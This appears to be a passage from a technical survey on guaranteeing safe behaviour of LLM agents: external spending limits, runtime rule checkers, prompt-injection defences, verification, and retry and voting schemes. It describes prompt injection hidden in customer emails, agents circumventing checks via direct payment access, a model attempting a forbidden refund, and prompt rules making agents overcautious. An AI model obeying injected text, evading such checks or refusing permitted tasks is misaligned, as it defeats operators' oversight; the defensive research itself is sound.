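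A token-by-token filter has no token to choose if every candidate fails. *RBCBF* deals with recurring unsafe text by going back to an earlier point in the answer and changing the token probabilities there. *BarrierSteer* (2026) applies the barrier condition to the model's activations instead, and uses a learned classifier to define the safe region.

All these guarantees apply to the classifier's score, as with the toxicity probes in activation steering. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves that, in a continuous-time model of a language model, controlling only the first token is enough to make any function that meets mild conditions a valid barrier function. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) explains that this token is added before the prompt and that the result holds for almost every choice of model weights. The theorem therefore applies equally to a classifier that detects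 toxicity badly.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give each answer a safety budget. A learned cost model assigns every token a cost of zero or more, and the software tracks the remaining budget. If the budget is 10 and the text so far has cost 7, a continuation that costs 4 would exceed it. The method looks for the policy with the lowest expected task cost, counting any answer that exceeds the budget as infinitely costly. Any positive probability of exceeding the budget therefore makes the expected cost infinite, so if the best policy has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability one.

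InferenceGuard, the software that Ji and colleagues tested, only approximates this policy. It samples several continuations, uses a second learned model to predict which will stay within budget, and keeps the best. It also replaces the infinite cost with a large finite one, which ranks unsafe continuations last but doesn't forbid them. InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers from Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, within a budget of 10, so the guarantee of probability one didn't carry over to the software. It kept 100% within budget for Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training.

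Even the 100% result depends on the cost model, because an answer counts as safe if its calculated cost is within budget. Ji and colleagues did not test prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards, and left open whether the theory extends to them. The score must also measure the harm that matters to the operator. A toxicity filter would let through a tool call that pays $5,000 to the wrong supplier, because the call contains no toxic language. A fixed payment limit below $5,000 would block it.

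## Enforcing fixed limits outside the model

A payment limit can hold on every run because the model never moves money itself. It only writes a request, and ordinary code can check that request before carrying it out. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds, with limits of €100 per refund and five refunds a day. The code approves a request only if the amount is at most €100 and fewer than five refunds have gone out that day. If the agent issues $n$ refunds of $a_1,\dots,a_n$ euros, the day's loss is

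$$L = a_1 + \dots + a_n \le 5 \times 100 = 500$$

The proof doesn't depend on any facts about the model. Both limits hold when the day begins, and the code rejects any request that would break either one, so both still hold after every step. If an agent asks for €5,000 a thousand times, the code rejects every request.

This check is a safety filter whose fallback is to do nothing, which works here because a customer can wait for a refund.

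Whether the €500 limit holds still depends on how the shop writes the code. If the count resets at midnight, the agent could issue five refunds at 23:59 and five more at 00:01, paying out €1,000 in two minutes. Counting refunds over the previous 24 hours prevents this. If several copies of the agent share the limit, the code must increase the count before it sends each payment, or two copies could each issue a fifth refund. If a payment times out, the code should count it as paid until the bank confirms that it failed.

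*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes fixed budgets for the tokens, calls, time and money an agent can use. It describes a case in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, and the company received a $47,000 bill. Nobody knows how many tokens a call will use until it ends, so a program that only compares past spending with the budget can overshoot by the cost of one call. With a $5 budget and calls that cost up to $0.20, the program should stop once less than $0.20 remains. If an agent delegates work, the budgets it gives to other agents must fit within its own.

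### Building the check

The procedure has five steps:

1. List every action the agent can take, including indirect ways to give money away, such as issuing gift cards or lowering the price of an order.
2. Remove the permissions it doesn't need. The refund agent has to read orders, but not run programs or edit customers' bank details.
3. Write rules for the details and order of the remaining actions. For example, the agent must confirm the customer's identity before it issues a refund.
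4. Check every action before it takes effect. The checking code should hold the payment password, and the agent should have no access to it.
5. Decide what happens after a rejection. The code can block the action, substitute another or ask a person. It should also block the action if the check itself crashes.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or tell the model to reconsider. The last option gives no firm limit, because the model then chooses the next action.

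Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a household robot agent with ten categories of hazardous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The agent completed up to 79% of the tasks in a category without rules, but none in any category with them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Each check took a few milliseconds, while an average run took about 10 seconds.

The researchers also gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Reviewers then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. Of the 89 programs that the rules didn't flag, 58 came from two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the requested flaw.

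A rule can list either what it permits or what it forbids. AgentSpec's rule for websites uses a list of trusted addresses, so it catches even sites that nobody has thought of. A rule that searches a program for the delete command "rm" is much weaker, because the model might delete the same file with a different command. For a limit to hold on every run, the check has to reject everything the operator hasn't explicitly permitted.

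### Rules about order and history

Sometimes every action in a run is permitted on its own, but the sequence breaks a rule. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give four examples:

| Rule | What the check must remember |
|---|---|
| Issue refunds only after a policy check | Whether the policy check has happened |
| Never change a file after its money-laundering check | Whether that check has happened |
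| Make at most two transfers | The number of transfers so far |
| After reading untrusted text, get confirmation before sending anything | Whether the agent has read such text and received confirmation |

A check that looks at each action separately misses all four violations.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules. It records every tool call and result. When the model proposes another call, Agent-C translates the rules and the record into logical formulas, and a solver determines whether the run could still satisfy the rules after that call. If the solver can't confirm this, Agent-C rejects the call. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call it accepts keeps the run compliant.

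In one test, a customer returned goods bought by credit card and demanded the refund through PayPal. The agent's instructions forbade this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried anyway. Agent-C compared the requested account with the order's payment record and blocked the refund. The agent then passed the case to a person.

The main tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench:

| Model and tasks | Runs without a violation, before and with Agent-C | Tasks completed without a violation, before and with Agent-C |
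|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

AgentSpec, with the same policies, reached only 84% compliance on Qwen3-32B's retail tasks and 79% on its airline tasks.

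In the last column, a completed task counts as a failure if the agent broke a rule, so the column doesn't show whether agents complete more tasks overall with Agent-C. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42% of airline tasks within the rules and broke a rule in another 30%. It could have completed any number of those tasks too, so its success rate ignoring rule violations was between 42% and 72%. Agent-C may have lowered that rate by as much as 28 percentage points, or not at all. It also increased Qwen3-32B's time per task from 333 seconds to 480.

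How a system handles a rejected tool call affects how many tasks the agent completes. Agent-C can regenerate only part of the call if the model is open, but has to request a whole new call if the model is closed. Qwen3-8B completed 42% of retail tasks with partial regeneration and 37% with new calls, without a violation in either case.

### Rules in code and rules in the prompt

In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues introduced a similar system, ContrAgent. Each contract states what the agent must do and what it may assume about its environment. ContrAgent turns each contract into a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and changes state after each action. In one example, a contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes $50, the automaton detects the violation and ContrAgent blocks the refund. It also tells the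 agent which rule the call would have broken and, where possible, what to do instead.

They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on customer-service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare. The company's procedures permitted some of the tasks and forbade others:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | None |
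| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| A second model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

Most of the small loss in completed tasks came from healthcare, where the agent could have tried again after a rejection but didn't. Putting the rules in the prompt made the agent too cautious, especially when there were many. On tasks with ten or more constraints, it completed 18% of the permitted tasks with the rules in its prompt and all of them with ContrAgent. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rules in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still blocked 98%, but the model completed only 68% of permitted tasks under it. Xiao and Liu work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software, so an independent test would be useful.

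These checks can forbid an action, but they can't make the agent act. Suppose the agent must send a confirmation after every refund. The agent could still send it at any point before the run ends, so no single action breaks the rule. ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the run and records a failure if the confirmation is still missing. A shop that needs every confirmation sent could have the refund code send it instead.

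### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

An agent that reads emails or web pages may mistake text in them for instructions. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, for example by hiding "send me the customer list" in a refund request. CaMeL, a design from 2025, stops such text from adding steps to the agent's plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's trusted request and writes a program for the whole task.
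2. A separate, quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text.
3. An interpreter (software that carries out the program) calls the tools and labels each piece of data so that it can control where the data goes.

Suppose an employee writes, "Refund the order mentioned in this email." The planning model writes a program that extracts the order number, looks up the order and refunds it. Because it doesn't see the email, the email can't add a step that sends out the customer list, but the email can still supply the wrong order number. The label shows that the number came from the email, so a rule could require that the order belong to the sender.

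The drawback is that the planning model has to write its program before it sees any results. An ordinary agent can work out a tool's output format from what the tool returns, but the tests in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) needed a full description of every tool's output format in advance to achieve reasonable performance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer, and finds that planning everything in advance is workable. However, if the request doesn't describe the starting situation, the plan has to cover far more possibilities, which lowers performance and raises costs. For example, ten unknown yes-or-no facts can produce 1,024 situations.

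Xiao and colleagues tried a simpler defence, ContrAgent, based on where data comes from. It blocks an action if the action's target, such as an email address, appeared in a tool's output but not in the user's request, and isn't on a list of legitimate targets for the task. When they replayed recorded attacks on 22 models, ContrAgent cut the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 72.6% to 71.8%. The lists of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real operator wouldn't have. In 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no harmful tool call. Some of those attacks only changed what the agent told the user.

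### Which agents software can verify in advance

An operator may want proof before deployment that no run can ever break a rule. Whether software can find such a proof automatically depends on the agent's memory and control structure. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, model an agent as a fixed program in which a language model randomly picks among the permitted actions. They then consider every sequence of actions that has any chance of occurring, so a proof about all these sequences covers every possible draw. They prove how complex the set of sequences is for three designs:

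| Agent's design | Type of set | Can software verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of memory | Regular: a finite automaton can recognise it | Yes, by examining every state |
| Each subtask must finish before the task that called it continues | Context-free: the automaton also needs a stack of unfinished tasks | Yes, for many rules, using existing methods for such automata |
| Unlimited memory that the agent can read and rewrite | Recursively enumerable: it can be as complex as the behaviour of any computer program | Not in general |

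For the last design, some questions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. One example is whether a program will ever reach a particular instruction.

Real agents have limited memory, but a model can read so many different texts that software can't examine every state. Koohestani and colleagues therefore group the states into a small number of abstract ones. If the operator knows the probabilities of moving between these abstract states, software such as ProbGuard can calculate the chance of reaching an unsafe one.

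A fixed check makes verification much easier because it stores very little information. Suppose the refund code tracks how many refunds have gone out (zero to five) and whether the current order has approval. That gives 6 × 2 = 12 states. Software can examine all 12 and confirm that the code never issues an unapproved refund or a sixth one. The result holds even if the agent has unlimited memory, because the agent can't change the count or the approval except through the code.

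*Automata from Agent Traces* instead learns automata from records of past runs. The automata have 7 to 43 states across twelve public datasets and reproduce new records almost perfectly. They are useful for predicting failures, but they only describe what agents have done and cannot stop the next run from doing something else. The refund code, by contrast, rejects a sixth refund even if no agent has ever tried one.

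### Where the limits fail

An agent can exceed its limits if it finds a way around the check. If the refund agent can run programs on a computer that stores the payment password, it can pay a customer directly. All the systems above assume that this can't happen. Xiao and colleagues trust the surrounding software to report every event correctly, and Kamath and colleagues assume that no other program changes the data used by the check. An operator can test part of this assumption by trying to make a payment directly with the agent's permissions. The attempt should fail.

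The rule itself can also be wrong. In the PayPal example, the shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. The rule printed in the Agent-C paper checks only whether the payment method's name contains "gift_card". Unless another rule or the refund tool checks who owns the card, a thief could send the refund to their own gift card, and Agent-C would correctly report that the agent followed the rule.

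Language models can write rules too, but they make similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write AgentSpec rules for the household robot. They report that these rules caught 71% of the hazards. One rule banned all pouring, even to water plants. For a self-driving car, o1 applied the speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane. Newer models may write better rules, but the operator still has to check them.

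Some rules are missing altogether. Xiao and colleagues tested their contracts on 5,435 records of unsafe runs and detected about 75% of them. Correcting the most important input to the contracts raised the detection rate by only 0.3 percentage points. They attribute the remaining gap to requirements that the contracts didn't cover.

An agent can also do harm while staying within every limit. The refund agent could lose €500 every day, or €182,500 a year. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, point out that a refund within the authorised amount may still need a manager's approval or the customer's consent. Their system combines the agent's permissions with the owner's rules and the website's description of each action, and applies the strictest result, so a manager's approval can't override a missing permission. Similarly, *Operationalizing CaMeL*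 (2025) notes that an injected prompt can make an agent that is allowed to send email leak secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL can catch some of these messages by checking where their contents came from.

Simple code can't enforce rules that depend on meaning. If a shop refunds only damaged goods, for example, another model has to judge whether a photograph shows a broken cup. Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard, a model that judges whether an agent's actions follow a written policy. With Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, DynaGuard raised compliance from 38% to 77%, but the share of tasks completed within the rules fell from 26% to 10%. In 17 hostile retail tasks, the agent did harm in 20% of runs with DynaGuard and 14% without it.

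A fixed limit can still cap the losses from the judge's mistakes. Suppose the refund agent requests 20 unjustified refunds a day, and the judge approves each with a probability of 2%. The expected loss is then at most €40 a day. If an attacker finds a photograph that fools the judge every time, the limit caps the loss at €500 a day.

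## Lowering the error rate with retries, checks and votes

A refund limit caps the shop's losses but doesn't improve the agent's decisions. An operator who can't improve the model can still run it several times and combine the results.

The idea is older than language models. In lectures from 1952, which appeared in print in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked whether a machine can be more reliable than its parts. His answer, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, was to build three copies and add a component that outputs whatever most of them agree on. If each copy is wrong with probability $\eta$ and the voting component misfires with probability $\varepsilon$, the result is wrong with probability

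$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

If each copy is wrong 1% of the time and the voting component never makes an error, the overall error rate falls to about 0.03%. If the component makes an error 0.1% of the time, the overall rate is about 0.13%, and most of those errors come from the component. Operators can avoid this by counting the votes with ordinary code.

Voting at every stage stops errors from building up, provided that each part misfires less than 1/6 of the time. To get very low error rates from unreliable parts, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle that should all carry the same signal. With parts that misfire 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires gives a wrong or unclear signal about 3% of the time, and a bundle of 10,000 does so only a few times in 10 billion.

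The formula requires the copies' errors to be independent. If all three copies fail on the same 1% of inputs, the majority vote fails on that 1% too. Von Neumann assumed that a part's error rate never depends on its inputs or history, but he called this assumption unrealistic. He also warned that a machine whose outputs return as inputs might retain its mistakes and perpetuate them. Language-model agents have a similar weakness because each step's input includes what earlier steps wrote.

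### Generate, check, retry

If a program can check the answers, the agent doesn't need a vote. It generates an answer, the program checks it, and the agent tries again if the check fails. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $s$ and the checker is perfect, the chance that at least one of $R$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-s)^R$$

With $s=0.7$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 97.3% for three attempts and 99.8% for five. If every attempt fails, the agent returns no answer, which is usually better than a wrong one.

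Most checkers let some wrong answers through. If a checker passes every correct answer and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-s)f}{s+(1-s)f}$$

With $s=0.7$ and $f=5\%$, about 2.1% of accepted answers are wrong. Extra retries can't reduce this share, because $R$ doesn't appear in the formula. But they do increase the number of wrong answers accepted, from 1.5% of tasks with a single attempt to 2.1% with unlimited attempts, because every task then ends with an accepted answer. In a job with 100 such steps, the chance that every accepted answer is right is about 12%.

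Hard tasks make this worse. If the model succeeds on only 10% of attempts, 31% of the answers the same checker accepts are wrong. A better checker helps much more than extra retries. With $s=0.7$, reducing $f$ from 5% to 0.5% cuts the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 2.1% to 0.2%.

Retries only work for actions that haven't taken effect yet, such as a refund request that is still a draft.

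### Thirteen models with three retries

Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, pairs every generation step with a check, which he calls a guard. The workflow moves on only when the guard passes the answer. If the guard rejects it, the software adds the error message to the prompt and the model tries again. For a workflow of $K$ steps to succeed with probability $\delta$, when each attempt passes with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the number of attempts allowed per step must be at least

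$$R \ge \frac{\ln(1-\delta^{1/K})}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

Ten steps with a 70% pass rate need six attempts each for a 99% chance of finishing.

Thompson tested 13 small open models, with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, on three programming tasks: a cache, a template engine and a password validator whose rules involved prime numbers. The guard ran a set of unit tests. Each model did 50 trials with a single attempt and 50 with up to three retries. For models that could follow the instructions, the retries raised success by up to 66 percentage points and used 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computation.

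If attempts were independent, the single-attempt rate would predict the rate with retries. The results often differ from that prediction:

| Model and task | One attempt | Predicted for four independent attempts | Measured with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-Coder 9B, template engine | 56% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, cache | 48% | 93% | 98% |
| Granite-Code 8B, template engine | 50% | 94% | 76% |
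| Yi-Coder 1.5B, password validator | 24% | 67% | 36% |
| Phi4-Mini 3.8B, cache | 60% | 97% | 58% |
| StarCoder2 15B, password validator | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, cache | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two models did about as well as they would have if their attempts were independent. Granite-Code, the smaller Yi-Coder and Phi4-Mini did much worse, so after one failure they were likely to fail again, even when shown the error message. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B never produced a working cache. The retry formula assumes that every attempt has some chance of success, and there was no evidence of that for this model.

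StarCoder2 had the largest gain in the experiment, but its reported figures are inconsistent. Thompson reports an average of 0.84 retries per trial. The 34% of trials that failed should have used three retries each, which alone gives an average of 1.02. Some trials may have stopped early, or the logs may contain an error. If the gain is real, it would mean that the error messages enabled the model to do something it couldn't do without them.

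In another experiment, the model wrote the tests as well as the program. The largest of three Qwen models succeeded in 70% of trials across six tasks, but in only 14% of trials on a password validator. Thompson found that the tests often checked for the wrong thing, such as error messages in the wrong order, so the guard rejected correct programs. He recommends that a person review the tests before the model starts writing the program.

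### Voting until one answer leads by k

For many steps, no program can check whether an answer is right. The operator can instead ask the model several times and use the most common answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues keep asking until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other.

Suppose each vote is correct with probability $p$, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins, with $j$ wrong votes and $j+k$ correct ones. Its probability is $p^{j+k}(1-p)^j$. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^j(1-p)^{j+k}$. The sequence with the correct winner is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely, whatever $j$ is, so the correct answer is also that many times as likely to win overall. Since one of the two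 must eventually win, the correct answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If $p$ is 0.99 and the task has 1,048,575 steps, the results are:

| Lead required, $k$ | Chance that a step is wrong | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

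Increasing the required lead by one vote makes errors about 99 times rarer, and a lead of four takes only 4.1 votes per step on average. Voting can therefore overcome the compounding of errors over a long run.

Voting works well only if each vote covers a small step. If the model wrote 1,000 steps at a time, each with a 99% chance of being right, only about 1 answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct. The software would usually have to collect tens of thousands of answers before two correct ones matched.

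### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

Each call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, covered one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk, and the model returned the next move and the new positions. It was wrong roughly once in 1,000 ordinary answers. At exactly that rate, requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of a perfect run and a lead of three would give 99.9%, so the experiment used three. The software sampled the first vote on each move at temperature 0 and the others at 0.1.

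Every move was correct. The moves cost about $3,500 in total, or a third of a cent each, according to the summary in *Ingest*. More accurate reasoning models would have cost more, because each call was more expensive and the task would still have needed over a million calls.

The software also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. In one of them, the model misread which disks it could move and repeatedly contradicted itself until it reached the 2,048-token limit. Long answers were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they tended to come up repeatedly on the same moves. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two moves in the whole run. Both were wrong much more often when the software accepted long answers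 and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers removed some of these cases.

One move needed 18 votes. On one peg, the largest disk, number 14, was at the bottom and the smallest, number 2, was at the top. In two sample answers, the model mistook disk 14 for the top one and so moved disk 13 onto that peg. One answer then listed disk 13 at the bottom of the peg and the other at the top. The software counted these as different answers, which split the votes for the same wrong move and made it easier for the correct move to win.

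### Steps that voting can't fix

The puzzle suits voting unusually well because each move has one correct answer, the prompt contains everything the model needs, and the strategy is known in advance. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post from Cognizant, where most of the researchers work, describes the result as flawless execution of a known plan. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could also solve the puzzle.

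Office work is harder to divide up. Two good replies to a customer almost never match word for word, so another model has to judge whether they mean the same thing, and its mistakes affect the vote. Someone also has to break the job into steps. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the model break multiplication problems into steps itself. With enough votes, it correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers it was given and about 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers.

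A single difficult step can also invalidate the calculation. Suppose the refund agent misreads one clause of the returns policy in 60% of draws, always in the same way. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the correct reading wins only 23% of the time, and raising the lead to four reduces this to 16%. The whole run can't succeed more often than this step does, however reliable the other million steps are.

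Average error rates can hide steps that a model tends to get wrong repeatedly. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. But each run had only about ten errors, so even if each error had a 10% chance of recurring, the second run would repeat none of them about a third of the time.

### When different models make the same mistake

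Using several different models should help if they make different mistakes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple model of voters that sometimes fail together. Nine voters usually make independent errors, but with probability $q$ they enter a shared failure in which each has a much higher error rate. If each voter is normally wrong 10% of the time and there are no shared failures, the majority is wrong about 0.09% of the time. If $q$ is 2% and each voter is wrong 90% of the time during a shared failure, the majority is wrong about 2.1% of the time, and adding voters can't bring this below 2%.

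Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the same formula as for the correlated steps of a run, nine votes were worth

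$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In both experiments, the majority did no better than the best single model, or barely better:

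| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation, AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

This comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the researchers picked the best model after seeing the results. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, and an operator wouldn't necessarily know in advance which to use.

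Voting can bring a small gain in accuracy. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models that were each about 82% accurate gained 1 percentage point by working together. If their errors had been independent, they could have gained 9 points.

When every model answers a question wrongly, neither voting nor choosing the best model for that question can help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures how often this happens. In one test, all 67 models, from 21 providers, missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). Chen reports rates of 7.9% for programming tasks and 12.7% for graduate-level science questions without answer options. Some of these failures might come from mistakes in the answer keys, which would make every model look wrong.

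Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models each fail half the questions, and any two of them both fail a quarter. All three might fail together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. In Chen's mathematics test, a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%, less than half the true rate.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both are wrong with probability

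$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used this formula to study pairs of open models that judged whether claims were true. It used probes to read the judgements from the models' activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' own error rates mattered more. If both models are wrong 10% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving both error rates at a correlation of 0.36 reduces them to 2.0%.

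Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. Letting the models discuss their answers doesn't necessarily help either. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), the most consistent effect of debate on groups of three agents was that they agreed more strongly on wrong answers.

Operators can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The method misses cases in which both models accept only the false claim.

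### Making the draws differ

Retries and votes help only if the model's answers vary. On a fully deterministic server, each draw therefore needs a new seed. Retries can also work with greedy decoding if the prompt changes, as when Thompson's software adds an error message.

New seeds don't help if most draws contain the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that one unlucky phrasing doesn't affect them all. If rewording the returns policy raised the share of correct readings from 40% to 60%, the same vote with a lead of three would be right 77% of the time instead of 23%.

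## Judging whether a bound is good enough to rely on

An operator who has measured an agent, filtered its actions and put fixed limits around it ends up with several separate guarantees. One may cover the agent's plan, another the situation it works in, and a third each action it takes. Before deploying the agent, the operator needs to know how likely the whole system is to stay safe and how far to trust that figure.

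### Adding up the layers

Bensalem and colleagues divide a system into three layers because the information for checking an action arrives at three different times. Their example is the caregiver's robot described earlier:

| Layer | When it checks | What it asks | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes anything | Does the plan fit the request, the rules and ethical limits? | A visit during a rest period |
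| Operational | Once the robot has sensed its surroundings | Does the system have approval to act in this situation? | A room closed for a clinical procedure |
| Functional | While the robot moves | Is each movement safe? | A resident stepping into the corridor |

Each layer relies on the one before it. For example, the functional layer's guarantee that the robot won't hit anyone holds only if the operational layer has set a suitable speed limit.

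The system is safe only if all three layers hold. Suppose they hold with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.999, so they fail in 1%, 2% and 0.1% of runs. By the union bound, the chance that at least one fails is at most 3.1%, so

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge p_U + p_O + p_F - 2 = 0.969$$

where $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$ are the probabilities for the user, operational and functional layers. This bound does not require the failures to be independent. The true probability can't be above 0.98 either, because the weakest layer has to hold too. Independence would give 0.9692, so assuming it gains the operator almost nothing here.

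Bensalem and colleagues give four formulas, which need different information. In their example, the layers hold with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, each pair fails together in 2% of runs, and all three fail together in 0.4%:

| Information needed | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often each layer holds | $p_U+p_O+p_F-2$ | 0.770 |
| Also how often each pair fails together | The first result plus the three pair probabilities | 0.830 |
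| Also how often all three fail together | $1-P(\text{at least one fails})$ | 0.826 |
| How often each layer holds when the earlier ones have held | $p_U \cdot p_{O\mid U} \cdot p_{F\mid OU}$ | 0.857 |

The second formula gives an upper bound, although the paper presents it as a lower bound. Adding the three layers' failure rates counts each run in which all three layers fail three times over, and subtracting the rates for the three pairs then removes that run three times. The formula therefore leaves these runs out of the failure count, which is why its result is higher than the exact 0.826. The same information gives a correct lower bound of 0.81, because all three layers can't fail together more often than any two of them do.

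The third and fourth formulas are both exact, so they should give the same result. They give 0.826 and 0.857 because the example's inputs are inconsistent. The joint failure rates used to calculate 0.826 imply that the operational layer holds in 91.6% of the runs in which the user layer holds, but the fourth calculation assumes 94%. The numbers are illustrative, but a reviewer who saw only 0.857 would have no reason to doubt it.

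Strong layers can't make up for a weak one. If the operational layer's probability falls to 0.75, the first bound drops from 0.77 to 0.62. Raising both of the other layers to 0.99 brings it back up to only 0.73.

All the probabilities must also cover the same period. Suppose the 0.999 in the earlier example applies to each movement, while the other two figures apply to a whole run of 100 movements. The functional layer could then fail in up to 10% of runs, and the bound for the whole system would fall from 0.969 to 0.87.

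The chances that the estimates are wrong add up in the same way. If the operator estimated each layer's figure at 95% confidence, the confidence that all three are right could be as low as 85%. To have 95% confidence overall, the operator needs about 98.3% for each figure, which raises the number of clean runs needed to support a figure of 0.999 from 2,995 to 4,093.

### Backups that fail together

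Sometimes one working layer is enough, as when three monitors check the same payment and any of them can block it. The same three failure rates then give very different results:

| Overlap between failures | Chance of harm if all three layers must work | Chance of harm if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 3.1% | 0% |
| Independent | 3.08% | 0.00002% |
| As much as possible | 2% | 0.1% |

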